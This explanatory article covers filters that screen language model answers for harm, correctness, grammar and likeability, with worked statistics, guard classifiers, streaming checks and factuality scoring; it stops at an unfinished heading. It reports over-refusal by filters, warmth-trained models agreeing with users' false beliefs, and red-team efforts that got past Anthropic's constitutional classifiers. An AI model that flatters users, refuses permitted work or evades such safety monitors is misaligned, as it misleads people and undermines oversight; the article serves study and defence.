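# Filtering language model outputs for likeability, correctness and grammar, and what the approval step costs

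## What an approval step does and the ways it can be wrong

A language model is a program that has learned to write text from large amounts of existing text. Many products built on language models put the model's answer through an approval step before showing it. Software, and sometimes a person, scores the answer and then shows, changes, replaces or withholds it. Developers also call this step a guardrail, a content filter or a moderation layer. In *PLLuM* (2025), for example, a program named Guard checks every answer from the Polish models for safety, factuality and legal compliance before a user can read it.

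Companies add an approval step because models still sometimes write dangerous, false or offensive text, however they are trained. But the step blocks some good answers and lets some bad ones through. It also changes the mix of answers that users get, even when each decision looks reasonable.

### One question, three answers

Suppose that a user asks how to treat a deep cut on the forearm, and that the model writes three answers.

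The first answer tells the user to press hard on the wound with a clean cloth, raise the arm, leave any broken glass where it is, and call an ambulance if the bleeding will not stop. It also says the wound may gape and show fat or muscle. The advice is sound. *Cuts and grazes*, from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), gives the same steps, and Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, also describes a deep cut as one that reveals fat or muscle. The second answer offers sympathy, recommends keeping the wound clean and suggests seeing a professional "if you are concerned". Nothing in it is false, but it is nearly useless to someone who is bleeding. The third, in calm and friendly sentences, tells the user to pull the glass out at once and fill the wound with hydrogen peroxide. The NHS warns against pulling objects out, and a Cleveland Clinic doctor advises against the peroxide.

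An approval step that checks only for gore will reject the first answer and approve the other two. If it then picks the one users would like best, it may well show the third. If it also checks for factual errors, it will reject the third answer too, which leaves the user with the vague one. The good answer is approved only if the check for gore allows medical detail.

The invented answers resemble real ones. *Accuracy of Prospective Assessments of 4 Large Language Model Chatbot Responses*, a 2024 test of chatbots on questions about emergency care, found vague language, omissions of critical information, and plainly dangerous advice, such as moving a person into fresh air after they faint without checking for injuries.

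### The parts of an approval step

The generator is the language model that writes the answers, and each answer is a candidate until something approves it. Scorers rate the candidate, each returning a number or a verdict on one criterion. A scorer can be another model, a fixed rule such as a list of banned words, or a person. A threshold turns a number into a decision. For example, if the harm score runs from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.5, a graphic answer that scores 0.7 fails and a vague one that scores 0.05 passes. The system then acts on the decision by showing the candidate, editing it, having the generator write another, or sending a fallback such as a fixed apology.

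The filters that Google offers to developers who use its Gemini models are an example of an approval step. Google's *Safety and content filters* shows the record of one blocked answer. The system rates the answer for hate speech, dangerous content, harassment and sexual content. The probability that it is dangerous content is 0.95, which is over the limit, so the system marks that rating as the cause, gives "safety" as the reason for stopping, and deletes the text. The model that generated the answer gets no feedback about the rejection.

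A generator can also refuse to answer, and these refusals should be counted separately from the filter's blocks. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) sorts every prompt into one of four outcomes: the filter blocked the prompt, the model refused, the filter blocked the answer, or the user got an answer. In one configuration, the filter blocked 24 harmless prompts and the model refused only three more, so most of the excess caution came from the filter. A keyword-based detector also miscounted one harmless answer, to a question about pineapples joining political parties, as a refusal. Some systems rely almost entirely on the generator. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models because of "the model's inherent safety".

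Screening a prompt is a different job from screening an answer. Strictly, a prompt filter is not part of the approval step at all, since it acts before the generator has written anything, though products often sell the two together. A prompt filter could not have told the three answers about the cut apart, because all three have the same prompt. (It has advantages of its own, cost among them.)

An approval step can also either judge each answer separately or choose among several. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) uses the term verification for the first, in which the scorer accepts or rejects each candidate independently. Drawing new candidates until one passes is rejection sampling. Choosing among candidates is ranking, and its usual form is best-of-n, in which the generator writes n candidates and the user sees the one with the highest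 score. Ranking always returns an answer, even if every candidate is bad, while verification can reject them all and leave the user with nothing.

Real systems mix the two. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) had a model generate up to four continuations of a text. The system returned the first with a toxicity score below 0.01 or, if none qualified, the least toxic of the four. On toxic prompts, this reduced the chance that at least one of 25 returned continuations was toxic from 0.87 to 0.31. The method could not reduce that chance to zero because the system had to return something even when all four continuations were toxic.

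### Four criteria

The four common criteria are that an answer does not cause harm or break the operator's policy, that it is correct, that it is grammatical, and that users like it. Guardrails AI's *The Guardrails Hub*, a catalogue of 65 ready-made checks, has separate entries for toxic language, factuality, gibberish and politeness.

Harm, correctness, grammar and likeability need separate scorers because an answer can pass any three and fail the fourth. An accurate, well-written and courteous account of how to poison someone undetected fails only on harm. An answer that gives the wrong date for a battle fails only on correctness. The peroxide answer is also incorrect, but a good harm scorer should catch it too because its advice is physically dangerous. "Press hard on cut, if blood not stop you call ambulance" fails only on grammar. The right instructions with a sneer at the user's clumsiness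 fail only on likeability.

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) separates fluency from truth by instructing the model that judges fluency, "Do not penalize false, implausible, or unsupported claims when judging fluency." This is the right instruction for a grammar scorer, but it means that a high fluency score is no evidence of truth. Harm and grammar are also separate qualities. When Welbl and colleagues asked people to rate text for grammaticality, the average was 0.97 with their harm filter and 0.98 without it.

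Likeability is the criterion most likely to conflict with another. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that when users stated a false belief along with their question, models trained for warmth had error rates 11 percentage points higher than the original models, because they agreed with the user more often. The experiment changed the generator, not a filter, but a scorer that rewards warmth would probably favour the same kind of answer.

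Somebody has to supply the reference for a correctness check, and references can conflict. If blood soaks through the dressing on a deep cut, the NHS says to put another cloth on top. St John Ambulance, in *What is severe bleeding?*, says to remove the dressing and press again with a new one. A scorer that checks answers against one of these pages could mark advice from the other as an error.

### The four outcomes

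Whatever the criterion, a candidate is either acceptable or not, and the approval step either approves it or blocks it. Take 100 invented candidates, of which 10 are unacceptable:

| | Approved | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptable (90)** | 84 | 6 wrongly blocked |
| **Unacceptable (10)** | 2 wrongly approved | 8 |

"Acceptable" here depends on the operator's rules. A children's app might have good reason to forbid any mention of fat and muscle, and blocking the first answer there would not be a mistake. Other blocks are hard to defend under any rules. *Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models* sent 200 emergency-department notes to OpenAI's GPT-4 through Microsoft's Azure service, and the content filter prevented a usable answer for three of them.

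In the table, the base rate is the share of candidates that are unacceptable before any filtering, here 10 in 100. Recall is the share of unacceptable candidates that the filter blocks, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of blocked candidates that are in fact unacceptable, here 8 of 14, or 57%. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, here 92%, but a filter that approved everything would reach 90%.

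Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is usually much higher in test sets than in real traffic. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran four prompt filters on 1,100 harmful medical questions and 1,000 ordinary clinical ones. Llama Guard, an openly available filter model, caught 1,085 of the harmful questions and wrongly blocked 74 of the ordinary ones, for a precision of 94%. OpenAI's moderation service wrongly blocked only 2 but caught just 506. More than half of the test questions were harmful. If only one in a hundred were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, Llama Guard would catch about 99 of the 100 harmful questions in every 10,000 but also block about 733 harmless ones, and its precision would drop to 12%. The OpenAI filter's precision would be about 70%, but it would still miss more than half of the harmful questions.

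"False positive" and "false negative" have opposite meanings in research on safety filters and research on checking solutions to mathematics and coding problems. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) treats "unsafe" as the positive class, as does Google's guidance on safeguards, where a false positive is a safe output that the classifier calls unsafe. In *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for such filters, a false negative is unsafe content that the filter classifies as safe, so users see it. For solution checking, Stroebl and colleagues define a false positive as an incorrect solution that passes the check, and Iyengar (2026) uses the same definition in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*. Under that convention, the filter in the table has a precision of 84 out of 86, or 98%, instead of 57%. "Wrongly blocked" and "wrongly approved" each have the same meaning in both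 literatures.

A filter can avoid wrongly approving outputs by blocking everything, or avoid wrongly blocking them by approving everything. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that, for a generator able to produce any finite string, a filter program can avoid both errors if and only if some algorithm can decide, for every possible output, whether it breaks the policy. A ban on a list of phrases meets this condition, but a requirement that outputs be true does not, even if it covers only statements of arithmetic. Every filter for such a policy misjudges infinitely many outputs. The theorem puts no lower limit on the average error rate, so a filter could still be right nearly all the time in ordinary use.

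### What users end up seeing

Counting errors treats each decision separately. The effect on the whole stream of answers follows from one formula. Write p(y) for the probability that the generator writes answer y, and a(y) for the probability that the approval step approves it. Then

**p(y | approved) = p(y) · a(y) / Z**

where Z is the sum of p(y) · a(y) over all possible answers, which is simply the share of candidates that get approved. The derivation takes one line: p(y) · a(y) is the chance that the generator writes y and the filter approves it, and dividing by Z turns that into a share of approved answers. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) works it through for coin flips, and Welbl and colleagues give the same formula for their toxicity filter.

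Suppose the generator's answers about the deep cut are split among the three kinds in the proportions below, and the filter is biased against gore.

| Kind of answer | Share written | Chance of approval | Share among approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, graphic | 50% | 0.2 | 18% |
| Vague | 30% | 0.9 | 49% |
| Fluent, false | 20% | 0.9 | 33% |

The filter raises the share of false answers from a fifth to a third, even though it has no rule that favours falsehood. In general, filtering multiplies an answer's share by a(y)/Z, so an answer becomes more common whenever its chance of approval, a(y), is above the average, Z, which is 0.55 here. Whether the answer is true or safe matters only as far as the scorers can tell.

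Welbl and colleagues measured a case where a widely used toxicity classifier had trouble telling toxic text from harmless text. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all the text their unfiltered model wrote, but in 4.1% of the text the classifier scored above 0.5. A filter that rejected everything above that score would therefore reject text containing the word, friendly mentions included, almost six times as often as text in general.

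The formula is exact when the system keeps sampling outputs until it approves one. If it samples only once, the formula applies only to users who get an approved answer, and the rest, 45% in the example, get the fallback. For best-of-n, a(y) becomes the chance that the other n − 1 candidates all score worse, so the highest-scoring outputs become more likely as n grows.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions, describes how far a filter moves a model's output distribution. For filters that only accept or reject, *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) shows that this divergence equals −log Z, where Z is the share of candidates approved. A filter that approves half of all candidates shifts the output by one bit, and one that approves one in a thousand shifts it by about ten. The divergence depends only on how much the filter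 rejects, so it is the same for a filter that rejects correct answers as for one that rejects an equal share of false ones.

Drawing more candidates does not correct the mix of answers that users see. Iyengar shows that with N draws, and a random pick among the approved ones, the chance of showing a correct answer is (c/Z) · (1 − (1 − Z)^N), where Z is the chance that a single candidate is approved and c is the chance that it is both correct and approved. For the detailed answer about the cut, c is 0.10. With one draw, 10% of users see that answer. With five draws, almost 18% do, and the share never exceeds c/Z, a little over 18%, however many candidates are drawn. Without the filter, half of the users would have seen it. A scorer also cannot raise the share of an answer that the generator never writes, so the generator would have to produce the answer that would suit everyone here, with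 the right steps and none of the gore.

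## Screening for harmful content and breaches of policy

In the example of the cut, a crude check for gore blocked the only good answer. To make finer distinctions, developers use guard classifiers, which are models trained to judge whether a prompt or an answer breaks a written content policy. Most are language models retrained for this one job, and they are usually smaller than the generator. Designs differ mainly in whether the model learns the policy in training or reads it each time, and in whether it checks a finished answer or one still being written.

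### How developers make a guard classifier

The developer first writes a policy that sets out, for each category, what is forbidden and what similar content is allowed. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) give an example for chemical weapons. Their rules forbid help with acquiring, purifying or scaling up restricted chemicals, but allow explanations of household chemicals and high-school chemistry. They call the rules on allowed content essential for limiting over-refusal.

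The next step is to collect labelled examples. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) describe an early and widely copied guard classifier from Meta. They took opening prompts from a set of human conversations and had a Llama model write both cooperative and refusing answers. In-house experts then labelled 13,997 pairs of prompt and answer. The categories were very uneven, with 3,915 prompts under criminal planning and only 89 under suicide and self-harm.

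Newer training sets are far larger, and other models wrote most of the examples. Qwen (2025), the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba, trained its classifier, Qwen3Guard, on 1.19 million examples. Models with safety training rarely write harmful answers, so the team used models without it to write them. It also paired unsafe prompts with safe ones of similar wording, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the classifier would not treat the word "make" as a warning sign.

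Language models make labelling errors, and people also disagree about the right label. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of language models to label its data and compared a sample of the labels with the majority view of three human annotators. The panel agreed with the human majority on 88% of requests and 83% of answers.

Qwen gave some of this disagreement its own label. The team trained a strict model and a lenient one on half of the data, ran both on the other half, and marked the items on which they differed as "controversial". An operator can treat these items as unsafe or as safe, and the better choice depends on whose policy produced the test labels. The usual measure is F1, which combines precision and recall into one score, with 100 as the maximum. On one public set of prompts, a mid-sized Qwen3Guard scored 90.8 when controversial items counted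 as unsafe and 76.3 when they counted as safe. On another set, from OpenAI, it scored higher when they counted as safe, at 80.7 compared with 68.3.

Training then adjusts the model until its output matches the labels, and the developer reads a score from that output. Llama Guard generates "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token (a word or piece of a word), and the score is the probability it assigns to "unsafe". Other classifiers replace the model's text-generating part with a small layer that outputs probabilities directly.

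### A fixed list of categories

Llama Guard had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. The same model judged prompts and answers, with slightly different instructions for each. In one example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the answer is to go to the zoo and steal one. The question is safe, but the answer falls under criminal planning. Some rules were strict. For example, if a user expressed an intent to self-harm, any answer without links to health resources was a breach, even if it was entirely supportive.

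The list of categories was in the classifier's prompt, so an operator could edit it. To train the model to follow such edits, the developers included examples in which they had removed the violated category from the list and changed the label to "safe".

Iris Content Guard, released by Reflection in November 2026, is a strong successor. It learns its policy entirely in training and takes no policy text as input. In one pass over a conversation, it returns 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category, and generates no text. By default, it flags an item if any score reaches 0.5. Reflection built it to review logged conversations, not to block live answers, but its tests are relevant to both uses.

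At default settings, the general model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash nearly equalled Iris on user requests, with an F1 of 88.5 against 88.8. Ovalle and colleagues then set each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe items. With these thresholds, Iris caught 78.6% of harmful requests and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. Iris also caught 93.2% of harmful answers, compared with 65.7% for the next best model.

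The gap arises because models that reason in writing before giving a verdict are nearly always certain when they reach it. Their scores cluster near 0 or 1, so there are few intermediate scores for a threshold to separate. Suppose such a model gives 8% of safe answers a score above 0.99. To reduce false alarms to 5%, the operator has to set the threshold above 0.99, and the filter then misses many harmful answers.

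These figures come from Reflection's test, which was built around the same policy used to train Iris, so they probably overstate how well Iris performs. On public test sets, after items whose labels conflicted with that policy were removed, the best general reasoning model had a slightly higher average F1 than Iris but used much more computing power. Iris also caught fewer requests about chemical weapons than the best competitor, 61.1% against 65.6%.

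### A policy read at run time

Changing the policy of a fixed-list classifier usually means labelling new data and training again. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that avoids this by taking two inputs, a policy and the text to judge. The model writes out its reasoning and then a verdict. The policy can be about anything. A gaming forum could screen for posts about cheating, for example, or a review site for fake reviews. An operator who finds a rule too strict can rewrite it and test the change immediately. OpenAI also published ready-made policies for teenage users, written as prompts for this model, with *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

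The flexibility somewhat reduces accuracy and speed. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which a model received several policies at once and was counted right only if it applied all of them correctly. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard did so for 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for the general model gpt-5-thinking and 52.2% for OpenAI's internal version, Safety Reasoner. OpenAI also reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate.

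Long policies seem to be a large part of the difficulty. In the benchmark *SafePyramid* (2026), gpt-oss-safeguard was much better at judging one rule at a time than at finding the broken rules in a whole policy. An operator could therefore check each rule separately, but a policy with twenty rules would then need twenty runs.

A model that receives a policy may also fail to use it. *LPG* (2026) tested this by taking texts that broke a known rule and deleting only that rule from the policy, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard for custom policies, did so in only 36%, so it usually kept enforcing the deleted rule. Llama Guard's developers had tried to prevent this fault with their deleted categories.

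*AdaGuard* (2026), a newer guard for user-written policies, returns an analysis and a list of the rules broken, so an operator can at least see which rule led to a block. Guards with a built-in policy are a poor substitute. In the same paper's tests, Qwen3Guard kept to its own categories even when its prompt contained a custom policy.

### Checking an answer while it is being written

Chat products usually show an answer as the generator produces it. If a guard classifier needs the complete answer, the operator must either make users wait or show them unchecked text. A streaming guard scores the answer after every token, and the system stops the answer once the score is too high.

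Training a filter to catch harm partway through an answer requires knowing where the harm begins, but most labels cover whole answers. Qwen located the starting point automatically. For each opening stretch of a harmful answer, several models wrote continuations, and the ordinary version of Qwen3Guard judged the results. If it rated at least 85% of them unsafe or controversial, the stretch was flagged as possibly harmful. Because a harmless opening can often lead to a harmful continuation, another model then judged the stretch alone, without considering what might follow. Qwen marked the start of the harm at the first token where both checks flagged the stretch.

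In use, the streaming version of Qwen3Guard flags an answer only after two suspicious tokens in a row, so a single odd score does not stop the answer. Working from partial text lowers its F1 score by about two points on average. In 813 answers where people had marked the first unsafe sentence, the first flag fell within that sentence about 86% of the time.

Even when a streaming guard classifies an answer correctly, it may act at the wrong time. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of an answer that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. Stopping there may cut off a legitimate explanation, but waiting may let the user see part of the procedure. In an example from *ADTGuard* (2026), a user asked for mockery of someone's weight in polite-sounding language. The risk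 score first passed 0.5 at token 105 of 236, when the user had already seen four of the answer's suggestions. A harmless answer of 424 tokens passed untouched, with a highest score of 0.0036.

Lenin and colleagues also found that a streaming guard may classify answers almost entirely by their prompts, which would make it little better than a prompt filter. In their first training set, 98% of the unsafe answers were harmful from the first token, so a classifier could do well using the prompt alone. They tested for this with pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, and the guard classified only 13.9% of the pairs correctly.

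To fix this, they trained the model further on 106,043 answers chosen to expose the fault. About half of the unsafe answers turned harmful only partway through. They then averaged the weights of the original and retrained models. The average F1 on six test sets rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false alarms fell by 38%. The resulting model scored 2.6 points higher than the best streaming version of Qwen3Guard, which has five times as many parameters.

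*SentGuard* (2026) checks output by the sentence, a compromise between checking single tokens and whole answers. The guard checks each finished sentence while the generator keeps writing, and the user sees only sentences that pass. This adds a short delay but gives the guard more context than a single token does. However, any form of streaming rules out some other methods, because once the user has seen half of an answer, the system can no longer draw another candidate or pick the best of several without the user noticing.

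### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

People constantly try to get round such filters, and Anthropic built its constitutional classifiers mainly to withstand these attempts. The classifiers cover a narrow area, chiefly information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of allowed and forbidden content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

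For the 2025 system, a model without safety training wrote prompts for every category of the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Other software translated, paraphrased and restyled these texts to make them more varied. The researchers added simulated attacks and a large amount of ordinary harmless text, then trained one classifier for prompts and another for answers.

The answer classifier worked token by token. From the text so far, it estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful, and the system stopped the answer once the estimate passed a threshold. A stop cannot be undone, so what matters in use is the highest score so far, not the latest one. Training on the highest score alone proved unstable, and Sharma and colleagues therefore moved to it gradually. If s₁, …, sₜ are the scores up to token t, the estimate that they trained was

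**pₜ = (1 − ω) · sₜ + ω · max(s₁, …, sₜ)**

with ω rising from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

An early prototype was too strict to use, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The improved version cut the success rate of automatically generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

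The best-known test of the 2025 work used the prototype, not the improved version with the low refusal rate. 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding one method that worked on all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic reports that in a later public demonstration, four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, one of them using a single method throughout.

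### Reading the answer together with the conversation

Classifiers that check questions and answers separately can miss harm that is clear only when the two are read together. For example, "Sure, here is the recipe" looks harmless unless the question was about nerve gas. The system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) therefore uses an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer in the context of the whole conversation. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this cut successful attacks by more than half but increased computation by 50%.

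To reduce computation, the researchers first screen every exchange with a classifier that uses less computing power. It passes any exchange it flags as suspicious to a more capable classifier instead of refusing. OpenAI does something similar in areas such as biology and self-harm, where small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant content and Safety Reasoner then reviews it. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has still used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of its launches.

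The first stage can raise many false alarms because the second stage clears most of them. Suppose a product generates a million answers, 100 of them harmful. The first stage flags 98 of the harmful answers and 5% of the harmless ones. Of the answers that reach it, the second stage blocks 95% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful answers | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 100 | 999,900 |
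| Sent on by the first stage | 98 | 49,995 |
| Blocked by the second stage | 93 | 500 |

If the first stage blocked whatever it flagged, users would lose about 50,000 harmless answers. With the second stage, they lose 500, or 0.05% of the total. If the second classifier costs 100 times as much per answer as the first, using both stages costs about 6% as much as running the second on every answer.

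A false alarm in the first stage thus mostly wastes computing time, while a miss can't be corrected because the second stage never checks that answer. It therefore makes sense to set the first threshold low. The 1% figure may be too low, though, because the second stage receives the harmless answers that look most like harmful ones, and it will probably make more mistakes on them than on ordinary text. If it wrongly blocked 10% of them, users would lose 5,000 answers instead of 500.

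### Probes on the generator's activations

The first stage of the final 2026 system is a linear probe rather than a separate language model. The probe uses the generator's activations, which are lists of numbers computed in each layer as the generator writes each token. It multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. Only the weights need training, on labelled exchanges like those used for any other guard classifier.

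The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the generator already computes. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, a probe on every layer would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. But a probe needs access to the generator's internals, which a company normally lacks if it rents its model through another firm's service.

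Single tokens can produce stray high scores, so the researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens in training. They also had to deal with harmful answers that begin harmlessly. If every token counts equally and carries the label of the whole answer, training penalises the probe for giving a low score to a harmless opening. They therefore weighted the error at token t by

**wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σ exp(zₖ/τ)**

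where zₜ is the averaged score before its conversion into a probability, the sum runs over all scored tokens, and τ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest scores. Harmless openings then count for little. A confident alarm anywhere in a harmless answer counts for a lot, as it should, because one alarm is enough to stop the answer.

When the probe flags an exchange, a classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores it, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The combination works better than either part alone. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, more so than two classifiers do.

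The researchers ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal, fewer than one in a hundred of the escalated exchanges. They compared four designs:

| Design | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
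| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

The reported reduction in compute of about 40-fold is measured against the single exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four designs. Compared with the previous generation of separate classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic estimates that the final design adds roughly 1% to the compute used for traffic to its larger model, Claude Opus 4.0. It also describes the refusal rate as 87% lower than the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. In the comparison above, the rate is about a third lower than the previous generation's, and the two intermediate designs refused less often than the final one.

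Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to break the final system's defenses. They found one serious weakness, after 30 hours, but no method that got answers to all eight target questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. A rate based on one finding is imprecise, so the system's lead over the two-stage classifiers may be partly due to chance.

The 0.05% includes every refusal by the system, even justified ones, so the system wrongly blocked less than 0.05% of all traffic. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, and the 2025 system's extra refusals were also more noticeable on chemistry questions. A working chemist is therefore likely to trigger the filter far more often than average.

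## Screening for factual correctness

Correctness is the hardest of the four criteria to screen for. A guard classifier usually needs only the conversation and the written policy, but a factuality scorer often needs outside information. For example, nothing in the sentence "The museum opened in 1902" shows whether the date is right, so the scorer must either have learned the date in training, look it up or work it out.

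Style is little help in judging correctness, because models write false statements as fluently as true ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain part of why this happens. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from many examples, but birthdays don't, so a model can reliably get one right only if the date was in its training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in that text, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. A second model trained on much the same text probably has the same gaps, so it does not provide an independent check.

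### Checking each claim against a source

Long answers mix true and false statements, so many checkers first split an answer into claims, short statements that are each true or false on their own. SAFE, a 2024 method from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to split the answer, rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, search Google for evidence, and judge whether the results support the claim. *FactAlign* (2024) used a version that searched Wikipedia instead, and reports that this version's counts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported claims.

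Judging every claim with a large model is expensive. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a cheaper way to do the last step, comparing a claim with a document. It trains small models to catch realistic factual errors written by GPT-4. The best of these models, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost.

The same work introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a given document. It scores checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims they approve and the share of unsupported claims they reject. A checker that approves everything scores 50%. In November 2026 the best scores were about 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, reached 79.51% with a three-model system that their company sells. The best single model on the public leaderboard, nimble-v4-max,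 scored 79.45%, a difference well within the margin of error.

Checkers with similar scores can make quite different mistakes:

| Checker | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 81.9% | 77.2% | 79.5% |
| Its Reader A alone | 89.1% | 66.6% | 77.9% |
| Its Reader B alone | 88.4% | 66.3% | 77.3% |

The combined system catches more errors than either of these two models, but it also rejects more supported claims. The largest of the benchmark's eleven datasets has 16,371 claims, about 8% of them unsupported. The system caught 91% of the unsupported claims in this dataset and rejected 15% of the supported ones. It therefore rejected roughly 1,150 unsupported claims and 2,280 supported ones, so two thirds of the claims it rejected had support.

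The loss is greater if the filter rejects a whole answer because one claim fails. Suppose a checker keeps 89% of supported claims and its mistakes are independent. An answer with ten claims, all supported, then passes only 31% of the time. Deleting only the failed claims discards less, but it can leave gaps in the answer.

Checkers make mistakes for different reasons on different subjects. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) found that the most common error on LLM-AggreFact was relying on words that the claim and the document share. On scientific claims, 41% of errors came from overcaution, where the checker rejected any claim unless the source stated every part of it. Some recorded errors may be faults in the test, since *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found ambiguous and wrong labels in similar benchmarks.

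Searching also introduces errors. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for checkers of academic citations, warns that a checker may treat a failed database lookup as proof that a publication doesn't exist. If 2% of citations were fabricated, about one in six of the citations flagged by the most precise model tested would actually be fabricated, compared with about one in 39 for the least precise.

### Supported is not the same as true

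A checker of this kind tests whether a source supports a claim, and the source may be wrong. If the search returns a web page that recommends hydrogen peroxide for deep cuts, the checker will approve the peroxide answer from the earlier example. It will also reject a true claim that the retrieved pages don't mention.

The test an operator needs depends on the product. A tool that summarises contracts should stick to the contract, even where the contract contains a mistake. Models still fail at this when given the document. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 leaderboard for summaries, on which the hallucination rate ranged from 6.5% to 19.2% among the newest models of four big developers (Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic). A user asking a medical question, however, needs a true answer, and the choice of sources matters as much as the checker.

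The 79.5% score on LLM-AggreFact measures only how well the system judges whether a given document supports a claim. The benchmark supplies the document, and Hobbs and Hinson switched off their system's web search for the test. A system that also has to find the right page will probably do worse.

### Measuring agreement between answers

When the operator has no source to check against, they can ask the generator the same question several times and see whether its answers agree. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), SelfCheckGPT, an early method of this type, is based on the reasoning that a model's answers should agree if it has learned the fact and will tend to contradict each other if it is making one up.

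Semantic entropy turns the disagreement into a number. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the steps. The generator writes K answers, and a second model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "1902" and "It opened in 1902" count as one answer. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the entropy is

**H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ**

and dividing by log K gives a score between 0 and 1. Suppose that six of ten answers say 1902, three say 1912 and one says 1921. The entropy is 0.90 (using natural logarithms) and the score is 0.39. If all ten agreed, the score would be 0.

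The weakness of semantic entropy is that a model can repeat the same mistake in every sample. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) measured how often all the sampled answers had the same meaning when a model had answered a question falsely. The share ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on financial summaries. Semantic entropy is zero when all the answers agree, so no threshold can separate these false answers from correct ones that are equally consistent. The generator's word probabilities helped somewhat. Among the answers in full agreement, they showed more uncertainty for false answers than for true ones on six of seven datasets, but with a large overlap.

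Rewording the question may expose some of these errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes wrong answers that become right when the question is reworded from those that recur however it is worded. Agreement checks are unlikely to catch the recurring kind.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested what a simple agreement filter costs. Each model answered 4,326 short factual questions twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the user would see the first; otherwise the system declined to answer. The error rates below follow from the scores that they published:

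| Model | Correct, no filter | Correct, filtered | Wrong, no filter | Wrong, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

With GPT-5, the filter removed about two thirds of the wrong answers and one in seven of the correct ones. Of the answers it let through, 75% were correct, compared with 53% before filtering. The filter also needs three model calls for each question instead of one. These models date from 2025, and results may differ with newer ones.

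### Running a calculation or a proof

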